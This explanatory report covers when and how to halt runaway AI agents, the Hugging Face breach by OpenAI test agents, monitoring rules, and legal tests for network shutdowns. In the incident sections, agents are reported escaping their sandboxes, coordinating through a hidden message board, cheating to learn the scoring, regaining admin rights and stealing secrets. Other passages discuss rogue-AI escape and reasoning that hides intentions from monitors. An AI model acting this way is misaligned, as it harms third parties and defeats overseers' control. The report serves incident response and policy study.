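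Imagine an alarm at a model provider, where purchasing agents seem to be placing huge numbers of unwanted orders. Staff expect to need T hours to find out which agents are at fault. They can leave every agent running until then, or halt them all until then. Either way they stop only the faulty ones afterwards, so the decision affects just those T hours. It depends on five other quantities:

- p, the chance that the alarm is real
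- s, the share of the runaway activity that the halt reaches
- L, the damage that the runaway activity does per hour
- C, the collateral cost of the halt per hour
- R, the one-off cost of restarting

On average the halt prevents damage worth p × s × L × T, and it costs C × T + R. Dividing both by T shows that a halt until staff find the cause pays when

p·s·L > C + R/T

This example uses invented figures: p = 0.5, s = 0.8, C = $1 million, R = $5 million and T = 6. The right-hand side is then $1.83 million an hour. Dividing that by p × s, or 0.4, gives a threshold for L of about $4.6 million an hour. The table shows the effect of changing one figure at a time.

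| Change | Threshold for L, per hour |
|---|---|
| None | $4.6m |
| Staff need 1 hour to find the cause | $15m |
| Staff need 24 hours | $3.0m |
| The halt reaches only 30% of the runaway activity | $12m |
| The collateral cost is $5m an hour | $15m |
| The alarm has a 9% chance of being real | $25m |

A slow investigation favours the blanket halt because the operator pays for the restart only once. In practice, C tends to rise as firms run out of stock and miss deadlines, so the formula makes long halts look better than they are.

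Even a good alarm can have only a 9% chance of being right when it goes off. Suppose agents run out of control in one hour out of every 1,000, and the alarm catches 99% of those hours but also goes off in 1% of the others. In 1,000 hours it would give about one real warning and ten false ones, so an operator who trusts it because it is "99% accurate" would halt far too often.

The rule fails when damage can't be undone, because it treats L as a steady loss that can be compensated later. If a faulty agent copies itself to machines outside the operator's reach, a halt an hour later may achieve nothing. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents where regaining control is "extremely costly" from those where it is "impossible", and a cost comparison makes sense only for the former. If an escape would cost $10 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening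 each hour, it adds $10 million an hour to L, which is enough to decide the comparison. At 1 in 100,000, it adds $100,000 and hardly matters. Nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth, so any such estimate would be a guess. Halting whenever in doubt can also do permanent harm, for example by cutting off emergency calls.

### Comparing the halt points

| Halt point | Who is hit | What the halt misses | How finely an operator can aim it |
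|---|---|---|---|
| Payment rail | Everyone who pays by that route, mostly people | Purchases on invoice, other rails, agents that do damage without paying | One card or token; all agents only if their payments carry a mark |
| Cloud | Every service in the halted region, and services elsewhere that depend on it | Agents with a backup in another region or cloud | One customer's account or servers |
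| Model provider | Everyone who uses its models, with or without agents | Agents on other providers' models or open-weight models | One access key, which may cover thousands of agents |

The rule needs separate figures for each of these. The figures below are again invented, with p = 0.5 and T = 6. The last two columns give the average gain over the six hours, after subtracting the losses the halt causes.

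| Halt | s | C, per hour | R | Threshold for L | Gain if L = $10m | Gain if L = $100m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked agent payments | 0.3 | $0.2m | $1m | $2.4m | $6.8m | $88m |
| Model provider | 0.6 | $2m | $5m | $9.4m | $1m | $163m |
| Whole payment rail | 0.9 | $50m | $10m | $115m | −$283m | −$40m |
| Cloud region | 0.4 | $20m | $30m | $125m | −$138m | −$30m |

The best halt depends on L, so it is not always the one with the lowest threshold. Stopping marked payments gives the largest gain while L is below about $16 million an hour. Halting the model provider is best from there to about $326 million an hour, and stopping the whole payment rail is best above that. With these figures, halting the cloud region is never the best choice, because it costs more than halting the model provider and reaches less. That could change if, for instance, most of the faulty agents ran in one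 region on many different models.

### Halting in tiers

If the best halt depends on how bad the damage is, an operator could start with a small halt and widen it as the damage grows. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes circuit breakers of this kind for markets where AI agents trade with each other. Automatic monitors would check for signs such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking over a resource, or agents creating new tools unusually fast.

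The mildest response would make transactions more expensive or limit the number of requests from particular fast-moving agents or from agents in one part of the market. The strongest would pause all non-essential agents. A pause would automatically refer the problem to somebody for analysis, and full activity would resume once they had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

Unlike a full stop, a rate limit can reduce harm without interrupting most honest work. A harmful agent limited to one order a minute instead of a hundred does 1% of the damage, while an honest agent that places three orders a day is unaffected. The limit also creates little backlog and avoids a cold start. It works badly when a single action does the harm, such as one transfer of a firm's entire savings.

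The paper also proposes giving every agent a cryptographic identity tied to a legal owner and requiring agents to deposit money before taking on risky tasks. An operator could then revoke one agent's identity and freeze its deposit. This would make T much shorter, at least for registered agents. But the proposal is for a market largely sealed off from the open internet, and the paper gives no numerical thresholds and reports no trial. In today's agent economy, programs that switch providers could cause the operator to move up the tiers faster than the damage justifies.

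Somebody also has to decide what triggers each tier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a scale of warning levels. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, level 3 a consistent pattern across several uses, and level 5 a fundamental loss of control with few ways left to contain it. These levels could guide preparations over months, but they are less suitable as triggers for a halt. Measurable harm is among the signs of level 4, and a halt triggered by that harm would come late.

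### Shutting down the internet to stop one AI

The widest conceivable halt is a shutdown of the global internet. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined this as a response to a rogue AI that has spread around the world and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. The study also considers detonating a nuclear weapon at high altitude, which would damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and sending specialised AI to fight the rogue one. Vermeer chose options that a government could in principle carry out alone and quickly.

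None of the three is reliable, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), a summary of the study. The internet has no central switch, so a complete shutdown would be nearly impossible without devastating economic damage.

Cost alone would not rule it out. The world produces more than $100 trillion a year, or over $11 billion an hour. If a shutdown stopped a tenth of that, and p and s were still 0.5 and 0.8, it would be worth the cost once the AI was doing about $3 billion of damage an hour. An AI that threatened human survival would easily exceed that. The weak point is s, because cutting the links between networks leaves the computers running. Copies of the AI could keep operating in any data centre that still had power, while the people hunting for them would lose most of their means of communication. A shutdown might slow the spread of new copies, but people would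 still have to search individual machines for the existing ones.

### How long it took to find the culprit at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best available case for testing these ideas, because the reports include times for both the damage and the response. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden code. The agents worked in sandboxes meant to be sealed off from each other and from the internet, but they could download software from an internal store called Artifactory.

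OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests that began on 8 July, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 used Artifactory as a secret message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's August technical report.

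| Date (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advise that they need not stop the test |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken administrator rights in Artifactory, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Tests resume with a rebuilt Artifactory |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
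| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server gives an agent its first secrets |
| 13 July | The attack on Hugging Face ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing whose agents did it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A new alert goes off at OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down the last known copy from the family of models mainly responsible |

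Attributing the attack took nine days from the first theft of secrets, and by then the attack had been over for a week. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* puts the delay at a week or more. METR dates the attack's decline to 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face was closing the security holes at about the same time.

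Halting the wrong thing would have been useless, however fast. The next table compares five possible halts.

| Possible halt | Likely effect on the attack | Who else it would have hit |
|---|---|---|
| Stop ExploitGym on 27 June until staff understood how agents got out | Prevents it | Other test runs |
| Block all outgoing traffic from the test environment | Prevents it | Research that needs downloads |
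| Withdraw OpenAI's models from customers | None, as the agents ran inside OpenAI | Every customer |
| Halt card payments | Probably none, as the agents used exposed passwords and free services | Shoppers |
| Close the flaws at Hugging Face and revoke stolen passwords | Ends it there | Few people |

Stopping all of ExploitGym would have been very imprecise. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of them. But the other agents were in test runs that OpenAI could repeat later, so the collateral damage, C, would have been tiny, and the halt would have been worthwhile even if the chance of real trouble was small.

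The length of a halt matters as much as how soon it starts. OpenAI took Artifactory offline on 5 July, and tests resumed two days later. According to the company, the people in charge of incident response had not yet realized that the agents were working together through a message board. The agents were back on the internet the day after tests resumed.

Hugging Face carried out a targeted halt without knowing which model was behind the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. This protected Hugging Face but did not stop the agents still running at OpenAI. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator rights. A halt aimed only at the first model would not have stopped these agents.

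The defenders also needed AI. Hugging Face used it to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Safety filters on commercial models blocked its requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers, so the staff ran an open-weight model on their own machines. A blanket halt of model providers would remove the same tools from anyone who had not prepared a substitute, and T would increase.

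### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since changed how it handles uncertain cases. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes automated monitors that examine a model's internal activity, written reasoning and tool use. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitors detect something worrying. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

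Responders now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas before they needed one to stop it. On 27 June they knew that the alert was genuine and which test had caused it, but they let the test run. The new rule would have called for a pause if the alert counted as serious enough.

The rule would also have helped on 19 July. With half an hour to clear the alert, responders would have paused the tests at about 12:33, but they only began stopping them at 17:37. At 14:43 agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including passwords for OpenAI's own security tools, and by 16:00 they controlled one of the underlying machines.

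The invented figures from the start of this section show when such a check is worth the wait. Suppose staff can recognise every false alarm within 30 minutes but still need six hours to trace a real one. Waiting half an hour allows an average of 0.2 × L in extra damage. It also saves an average of $3 million, because it avoids half an hour's collateral cost ($0.5 million) and, in the half of cases where the alarm is false, a $5 million restart. Checking first is therefore better as long as L is below $15 million an hour. Above that, the operator should stop everything immediately and check afterwards. If the operator checks first and the alarm does not prove false, a halt is worthwhile when L is above about $2.4 million an hour.

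OpenAI is also building tools that can halt tests by workload, type of agent or type of test, and a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds to the alert. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. A company selling cheap agents might struggle to afford that.

The monitors also have a weakness, because research cited in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) shows that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune that the company trains its models in a way meant to keep them from hiding their intentions in that reasoning. OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have caught the agents more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but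 it is the company's own judgement in hindsight.

### Stopping early or waiting

Speed is a strong argument for an early blanket halt. At Hugging Face the agents went from running code on one machine to controlling several groups of machines in under 13 hours, mostly over a weekend. Few organisations could identify the agents responsible in that time. People also tend to explain early warnings away, and a fixed rule to stop protects against that. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings, and that a team there had noticed agents using a message board and the internet as early as May.

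An operator can also end a halt that proves mistaken, but nobody can undo the theft of a secret. And the operator may bear little of the damage from waiting. OpenAI would have borne the losses from stopping its tests in June, but much of the harm from letting them run fell on Hugging Face. A company in that position is likely to wait too long unless a rule or a regulator pushes it to stop sooner.

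The same incident also supports the case for waiting. The halts that would have worked were all close to the source and affected few outsiders. Withdrawing OpenAI's models from every customer would have been expensive and pointless, but an authority in a hurry could easily have ordered it, because on 16 July nobody outside knew which model was involved. The suspension of June 2026 shows how quickly an order can cover all of a model's users.

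False alarms also do more harm outside a laboratory. A paused test run can resume later, but a factory that misses a delivery loses a day's production. Each unnecessary halt gives owners a reason to prepare a way around the next one. Announced thresholds can also set off a rush to act before the halt begins, as they sometimes do on stock exchanges. Whoever orders the halt may not bear these harms, so an official who fears blame for a disaster may stop too much, just as a company may stop too little.

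The case for stopping early seems much stronger for activity inside a company's own test environment than for a payment rail or a whole model provider. For the latter two, it seems better to check briefly, then impose the narrowest halt that would stop most of the damage, unless there are signs that agents are about to do something irreversible. OpenAI combined the two approaches after 20 July by first pausing every research run in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewing the runs one by one and letting the safe ones resume.

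A broad halt is easier to justify if it has a clear way to end, but there is little guidance on when a paused AI activity may resume. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a long, AI-assisted literature search for such rules. Outside the protection of model files against theft, the search found no numbers, only phrases such as "reduced to an acceptable level". The closest proposal, by Alaga and Schuett, requires more safety to resume than to avoid a pause in the first place. That would have been useful on 7 July, when OpenAI restarted its tests after fixing the flaw it had found, and the agents found another flaw a day later.

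## Legal tests for ordering a network shutdown

Unlike a company that pauses its own research, a government that orders a network shutdown restricts other people's rights to speak, get information and do business, so it must justify the order in law. Courts in many countries judge such orders by much the same test, which centers on proportionality. The shutdown must serve a legitimate aim, be necessary to achieve it, and not do more harm than good.

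### One order put through the test

Suppose false videos about child kidnappers are spreading on messaging apps in a district of 500,000 people, and mobs have attacked three strangers. A district official orders phone companies to cut off all mobile and fixed internet for seven days.

| Part of the test | What a court asks | The seven-day order |
|---|---|---|
| Basis in law | Does a published law let this official give this order? | Fails if only the home secretary may sign it |
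| Legitimate aim | Does the law accept the purpose? | Preventing attacks qualifies; hiding criticism of the police would not |
| Suitability | Does the measure help at all? | Probably, since the videos stop spreading, but rumours still travel by phone call and the police lose a way to deny them |
| Necessity | Would a milder measure do? | Doubtful, since officials could block only the messaging apps |
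| Proportionality in the narrow sense | Is the gain worth the harm? | Depends on how many attacks it prevents, against 3.5 million person-days offline |

Necessity is the most disputed part of the test. Suppose officials expect ten more attacks and think a full shutdown would prevent six of them, while an app block would prevent five. In the German version of the test, a milder measure rules out a harsher one only if it is equally effective, so the shutdown passes this step and goes on to the final weighing. The Canadian version requires the government to restrict rights as little as possible, which favours the app block.

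The legal scholar David Bilchitz thinks the German version allows almost any policy, while the Canadian one, read strictly, rules out almost any policy because somebody can usually think of a slightly milder one. He wants courts to list the feasible alternatives, keep those that substantially achieve the aim, and compare their effects on people's rights. The app block would probably win that comparison unless the sixth attack was likely to kill many people.

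India's Supreme Court discussed all three versions in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* (2020), its ruling on the Kashmir shutdown. It noted that an earlier Indian judgment had combined the German stages with Bilchitz's method. But the Court's own summary permits only the least restrictive measure, which is closer to the Canadian version. An Indian official therefore can't be sure how strict a court will be.

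### Orders without a proper basis in law

Many governments lose before a court considers whether the shutdown was necessary. In June 2009 a criminal court in Denizli, Turkey, ordered the blocking of a website whose owner was charged with insulting the memory of Atatürk, the country's founder. The authorities blocked all of Google Sites, the public service that hosted it, including the site where Ahmet Yıldırım published his academic work. When he complained, the Denizli court replied that there had been no other way to block the offending site. He still couldn't reach his own site in April 2012.

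In *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights found that a Denizli court's block on all of Google Sites violated Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. The block was not "prescribed by law" because people could not reasonably have foreseen it, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Turkish block on Google site breached Article 10 rights, rules Strasbourg* (2013). A summary in the legal newsletter IRIS adds that the Denizli court had not weighed the interests at stake, and that Turkish law did not require it to ask whether blocking all of Google Sites was justified.

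Vladimir Kharitonov lost his Russian website because it shared an IP address with a site about drugs. Russian courts rejected his complaints, and in 2014 the Constitutional Court refused to consider his case, as *ECtHR finds Russian website blocking approach contrary to Article 10 ECHR* (2020) recounts. In *Vladimir Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020), the European Court ruled in his favour, criticising several gaps in Russian law:

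- Nobody had to assess the collateral effects before blocking an address.
- No court or other independent body had to approve the block.
- The authorities did not have to notify the owners of other affected sites, who could not see the decision either.

The court ruled unanimously and ordered Russia to pay Kharitonov €12,000, according to Access Now's *Collateral website blocking unlawful* (2020). Access Now describes the ruling as finding collateral blocking disproportionate, but the more basic problem was a law that gave the regulator, Roskomnadzor, too much freedom, so the judgment doesn't rule out every block that affects bystanders. The court decided three more Russian cases the same day. Voorhoof's *ECtHR* (2020) says they included blocks on a whole site over one page and on entire media outlets.

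The judgments did little to restrain Russia, which stopped being bound by the Convention in September 2022. Spain is still bound by it, so the owners of sites blocked during football matches could raise similar objections there.

The court of the West African regional bloc ECOWAS has applied the same requirement to full shutdowns. In June 2020 it ruled that Togo had violated freedom of expression by cutting off the internet during anti-government protests in September 2017. The government cited national security but could not point to a law that authorised the shutdown. The court awarded each applicant two million CFA francs, roughly $3,400. In July 2022 it ruled that Nigeria's seven-month suspension of Twitter had also lacked a legal basis.

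Rosson and Anthonio report that the ECOWAS Court declared a shutdown in Senegal unlawful in 2025. In Kenya, a group of organisations has challenged four shutdowns before the High Court. The International Criminal Court has recognised a link between internet shutdowns and crimes against humanity, though in a policy document rather than a judgment.

Togo's record shows that a court ruling may change little. In 2025, the authorities there throttled the internet and blocked Facebook, Signal, Telegram, YouTube and the search engine DuckDuckGo, some of them for as long as three months. A government that loses in court because no law authorized its shutdown can also pass such a law and continue ordering shutdowns.

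### Kashmir before the Supreme Court

India had a law on shutdowns, so its judges had to consider more than whether one existed. Anuradha Bhasin, executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, could not publish her Srinagar edition after the shutdown of August 2019, and she asked the Supreme Court to restore communications. The government first claimed it was entitled to keep its orders secret. It then produced only samples, saying that officials withdrew and changed the orders from day to day. The judges did not accept this as a reason to withhold the rest.

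On 10 January 2020 India's Supreme Court held that the constitution protects speech and business conducted over the internet. It took no position on whether internet access is a fundamental right, because no lawyer had argued the point. It also held that the authorities must publish every suspension order so that people can challenge it, and that they may not suspend service indefinitely. According to Global Freedom of Expression's summary of the ruling, *Anuradha Bhasin v Union of India & Ors* (2020), the authorities may still order a complete shutdown if it is temporary, necessary and proportionate.

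The court told officials to review their orders, revoke any that broke the law, and consider allowing government websites, limited e-banking and hospital services, but it did not restore anyone's connection. Mukhopadhyay and Gupta (2020), in *Jammu & Kashmir Internet Restrictions Cases*, criticise the decision for giving no immediate relief to 12.5 million people.

Bhasin separately claimed that the restrictions had silenced the press. The court rejected this claim because she had no evidence that other newspapers in the area had been unable to publish, which is hard to prove from inside a communications shutdown.

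In May 2020, during the pandemic, the court considered a challenge to Kashmir's 2G speed limit but left the matter to a special committee. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Covid-19 and the Indian Supreme Court's refusal to lift internet restrictions* argues that in doing so, the judges failed to apply their own January ruling. Full-speed mobile data returned 13 months after that ruling.

### India's suspension rules

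Until 2017, Indian magistrates shut down the internet under a general power to prevent danger. Rules issued that year moved the decision to more senior officials and required a public emergency or a threat to public safety. The table includes what the Supreme Court and the government have added since.

| Step | Who | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Written order with reasons | The home secretary of India or of the state; if that is not feasible, an authorised senior official | Before service stops |
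| Confirmation of an authorised official's order | The home secretary | 24 hours, or the order lapses |
| Copy to the review committee | The home secretary | Next working day |
| Finding on whether the order is lawful | A committee of three senior civil servants | Five working days |
| Further reviews, added by the court in 2020 | The same committee | Every seven working days |
| End of the order, added by the government in November 2020 | | 15 days at most |

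New rules in November 2024 kept the 15-day limit. An authority can still issue a fresh order when the old one runs out.

India's review of shutdown orders is weak because no judge or outsider sits on the review committee. It also often comes too late. The Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre found that about 90% of regional shutdowns worldwide, the kind India mostly uses, lasted less than a week, so a shutdown may be over before the committee has to meet.

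Human Rights Watch and India's Internet Freedom Foundation reported in 2023 that 11 of the 18 Indian states that had shut down the internet in the previous three years had failed to publish their orders, which the Supreme Court required them to do. Someone who can't see an order will struggle to show a judge that it was disproportionate.

### Do shutdowns achieve their aims?

To assess suitability, a court must judge whether a shutdown serves its aim. It can't do this if nobody has stated the aim, and governments rarely provide the facts it needs. Whenever authorities acknowledged a protest-related shutdown in 2025, they cited national security or public safety, though most of the protests were against the government or led by the opposition. In 389 of the 916 shutdowns in the Internet Society's record, researchers could not confidently identify a more specific motive than a government order.

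Jan Rydzak's *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019), the best-known study of protests during shutdowns, compares daily records of protests and shutdowns across Indian states in 2016. Violent protest increased during shutdowns, while the effect on peaceful protest was unpredictable. Rydzak argues that a peaceful march takes more coordination than a riot, so people who can't communicate are more likely to turn to violence.

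However, officials are likely to shut down the internet when they expect violence, so a rise in violence may only mean that they predicted it correctly. A comparison of whole states also can't show exactly what happened in one disconnected town, especially if reporters there can't send their stories. The study therefore doesn't prove that shutdowns cause riots, but it also doesn't support the claim that they calm protests.

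Exam shutdowns should be easier to test, because authorities could compare proven cheating in places with and without them. Governments do not seem to have published such comparisons, even though the Internet Society's count of these shutdowns rose from 17 in 2019 to 85 in 2024. In December 2021, an Indian parliamentary committee complained that the national government kept no records of shutdowns by the states and had not studied whether shutdowns worked.

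A shutdown can achieve a purpose that no court would accept. For example, if soldiers are shooting protesters, cutting the internet probably delays the spread of pictures of the shootings.

### The case for emergency discretion

India's government lawyers argued for wide discretion in the Kashmir case, citing 71,038 terrorist incidents and 14,038 civilian deaths in the region since 1990. They said that local officers knew the danger and that judges should not replace those officers' views on national security with their own. They also said it was impossible to separate troublemakers from ordinary citizens or to block only some websites, which officials had tried without success in 2017.

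These arguments are strongest in the first hours of a riot, when waiting for full proof could lead to deaths, and much weaker after five months. For emergencies, India's rules let an authorised official act first and get confirmation within a day.

The judges agreed that terrorists use the internet and that officials need some choice of methods. But they rejected the argument that selective access was technically impossible, because accepting it would give the government "a free pass to put a complete internet blockage every time". Eight days after the ruling, officials issued Kashmir's first whitelist, which showed that they could allow selective access, though many of the listed sites barely worked.

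UN bodies have opposed shutdowns more firmly, though their statements do not bind national courts. In 2016 the Human Rights Council condemned deliberate disruption of online information "in violation of international human rights law", wording that leaves room for some lawful restrictions. A 2022 UN report warned governments against shutdowns in any form, according to Global Network Initiative's *Network Disruptions*. The initiative, an alliance that includes technology companies and rights groups, believes large-scale shutdowns almost always fail the tests of necessity and proportionality.

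Phone companies have to carry out these orders. Vodafone's *Network Shutdowns in a Connected World*, published in September 2026, proposes a framework that closely follows the courts' test. A government would have to show that the shutdown has a clear legal basis and a legitimate aim, that there is strong evidence of a specific threat, that no milder alternative exists, and that the benefits outweigh the harm. If it failed any of these requirements, the shutdown should not go ahead. Vodafone also wants written orders, independent oversight and public reports on whether each shutdown worked.

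Vodafone's external affairs chief, Joakim Reiter, said that blanket shutdowns are "never proportionate", but the company accepts that narrow, short restrictions may be justified in exceptional cases. Vodafone loses business when its network is off, so it has an interest in strict rules. It also has limited power to resist. According to its page on *network shutdowns*, its local companies interpret demands as narrowly as the law allows and ask officials to clarify or change any that seem too broad.

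### What the test would ask of an order to halt AI agents

Human-rights law mainly binds governments, so it would apply to a regulator's order to halt AI agents, but not in the same way to a model provider that suspends them under its own contracts. Stopping purchasing agents would mostly restrict trade rather than speech. The Indian ruling protects both, but the European rulings rest on freedom of expression, so a European firm might have to argue from its property rights instead.

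Suppose a regulator wants a model provider to stop agents that are placing thousands of unwanted orders. It would need evidence of how many orders were faulty, which accounts they came from and why they were likely to continue. It would also have to list milder measures and explain why they were not enough. If the faulty agents share an access key with many agents that work properly, the regulator should explain why nobody could cancel the faulty agents' payment tokens instead. In an emergency, an official could act on less evidence, as long as a more senior official had to confirm the shutdown within hours.

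The order should list the models, customers and activities it covers, and any exemptions. After the Kharitonov ruling, a regulator in Europe would be wise to estimate the effect on bystanders before issuing one. The provider could tell the regulator how many accounts would be affected, but not always how many people depend on them.

The order also needs a time limit, but its expiry should not restart the agents automatically. The order could lapse after, say, 48 hours unless the regulator renewed it with new evidence. Once it lapsed, the provider would decide whether to restart the agents and could keep them halted until it had repaired them.

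The regulator should publish the order immediately, so that customers know to take over urgent work and can challenge the halt. The regulator may have good reason to keep a dangerous technique secret. The Indian ruling allows a government to withhold sensitive passages if it justifies this to the court. The US government went further in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic, which left the danger out altogether.

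Someone outside the agency that issued the order should review it, with the power to narrow or end it and a duty to hear affected customers. India's review timetable would be too slow. Under it, the suspension of Fable 5 on 12 June would have needed a first review by 19 June and a second by 30 June, the day the government lifted the last controls.

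## Who supervises technology providers, and who may order an AI service halted

A regulator can order a halt only if the law gives it power over the company. Banks have long had supervisors, but the cloud companies they rent from mostly had none. The European Union and the United Kingdom have changed that for critical third parties, technology suppliers whose failure could endanger the financial system. Their rules are probably the closest thing to a working model for supervising an AI provider that many firms depend on.

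### How finance regulators reach a cloud company

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for computing and communications services. The EU's supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and markets use data from these registers to identify the most important suppliers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The authorities considered factors such as how hard a supplier would be to replace and how concentrated the market is, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. On 18 November 2025 they published a list of 19 suppliers. It includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as well as data centre operators, telecom companies and specialist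 financial technology firms, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*.

One of the three authorities acts as Lead Overseer for each supplier on the list and can demand documents and carry out inspections. If a supplier refuses to cooperate, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. The maximum total is less than two days' turnover.

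The overseer can only recommend that a supplier fix a risk. If a serious risk remains, national regulators can, as a last resort, require the financial firms they supervise to suspend their use of the service or end the contract. They must first consider whether this would endanger the firms' own operations. A suspension would leave the service running for hospitals and shops, so the collateral damage would fall mainly on the financial firms and their customers.

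In the UK, the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority set the rules and investigate (HM Treasury, 2024). Designation usually begins with a regulator's recommendation and takes about six months, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*. The regime began on 1 January 2025, but HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026) dates the first designations to 13 July 2026. They cover companies in the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups.

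The four companies must show that they can keep their important services to finance running through severe but plausible disruptions. They must test this with scenarios, rehearse their incident plans with financial firms and report serious incidents. The regulators can bar a company that breaks the rules from serving financial firms. They do not oversee the companies' other business, according to HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026).

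The four providers Britain has designated include neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, and the European list also seems to contain no company whose main business is AI models. Google and Microsoft are on both lists and sell models through their clouds, so supervisors may be able to oversee those models where financial firms depend on them. But supervising the clouds would not have kept Claude Fable 5 available in June 2026, because Anthropic withdrew it from all of them.

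### Exit plans and sudden halts

DORA also requires a financial firm to plan how it would leave a supplier that supports an important function. The firm must identify alternatives, work out how to move its data and services without disrupting customers, and test the plan.

Suppose a bank uses an AI model to screen payments for fraud, and its exit plan allows six months for moving to another model. That plan would help if the supplier raised its prices or slowly declined. In June 2026, however, customers lost Fable 5 less than five hours after the government's letter arrived. To keep screening payments through a halt like that, the bank needs a second model it has already tested, or an older fraud filter it can switch back on the same evening.

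The firm also needs to know everywhere the halted model is in use. Greenberg Traurig advises firms to check model nicknames, routing rules and fallback settings, any of which could still point to a suspended model. It also advises them to record when access stopped and what replaced the model. Those records would help if the firm later had to show a regulator, or a customer with a claim, what it did during the halt.

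### Who can stop an AI service today

Perez points out that an ordinary program carries out the model's requests, so anyone who controls that program can stop the agent by revoking a login or closing an account, whatever the model produces. As a result, the power to halt an agent is divided.

| Who | What they can stop | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Its model, for one customer or for everyone | The agent's program, perhaps with another provider's model |
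| Cloud company | A customer's servers or whole account | Copies on other clouds |
| Firm that deploys the agent | Its own agent, by withdrawing logins and payment tokens | Other firms' agents with the same fault |
| Court | Whatever the parties before it control | Copies and services in other hands |
| Regulator | Whatever the law in its field covers, such as a permit or a product's sale | Activity outside that field or country |

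The provider, the cloud company and the deploying firm can usually halt a service at once, under their contracts and through their control of the accounts. Courts and regulators need a legal basis, which often comes from a law written for another purpose. California's motor vehicle department suspended the permits of the driverless-taxi company Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. A Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022. The US government used export controls against Anthropic.

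### Four questions about any stop

Perez, a law professor, argues that the ability to stop a system depends on more than a kill switch. He asks what can technically be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts in that decision.

All of these questions have simple answers for an escalator, since anyone who sees a trapped passenger may press the stop button. Even so, in February 2026 riders passed a man caught in an escalator near Boston for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it, and the man died ten days later.

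Who supervises an AI service and who may halt it are much less clear-cut when purchasing agents order too many parts. The model provider can block an access key, and the plant can cancel a payment token. The distributor may be the first to notice the strange orders, but it can only refuse them. It would need a quick way to get a credible warning to someone who can stop the agent.

After a refinery fire in 2012, California adopted a rule to address a similar gap at refineries. The rule gave every employee the authority to recommend a shutdown on safety grounds and authorized the qualified operator in charge to order one.

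### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

To find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses that had 1,480 entries in May 2026. He used 80 to develop his classification. He then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400 by whether AI was central to the harm, what (if anything) stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez settled disagreements under a written procedure and decided the cases involving agents or physical harm himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental.

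| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| A government agency or executive order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud company | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 |

The system was not stopped in 80% of the incidents, and a built-in kill switch was the rarest way of stopping one. Perez classed none of the 972 unstopped cases as impossible to stop in principle. In 340 of them, someone had a way to stop the system but did not use it. The other 632 cases lacked either the legal authority to stop the system (506) or the technology (126).

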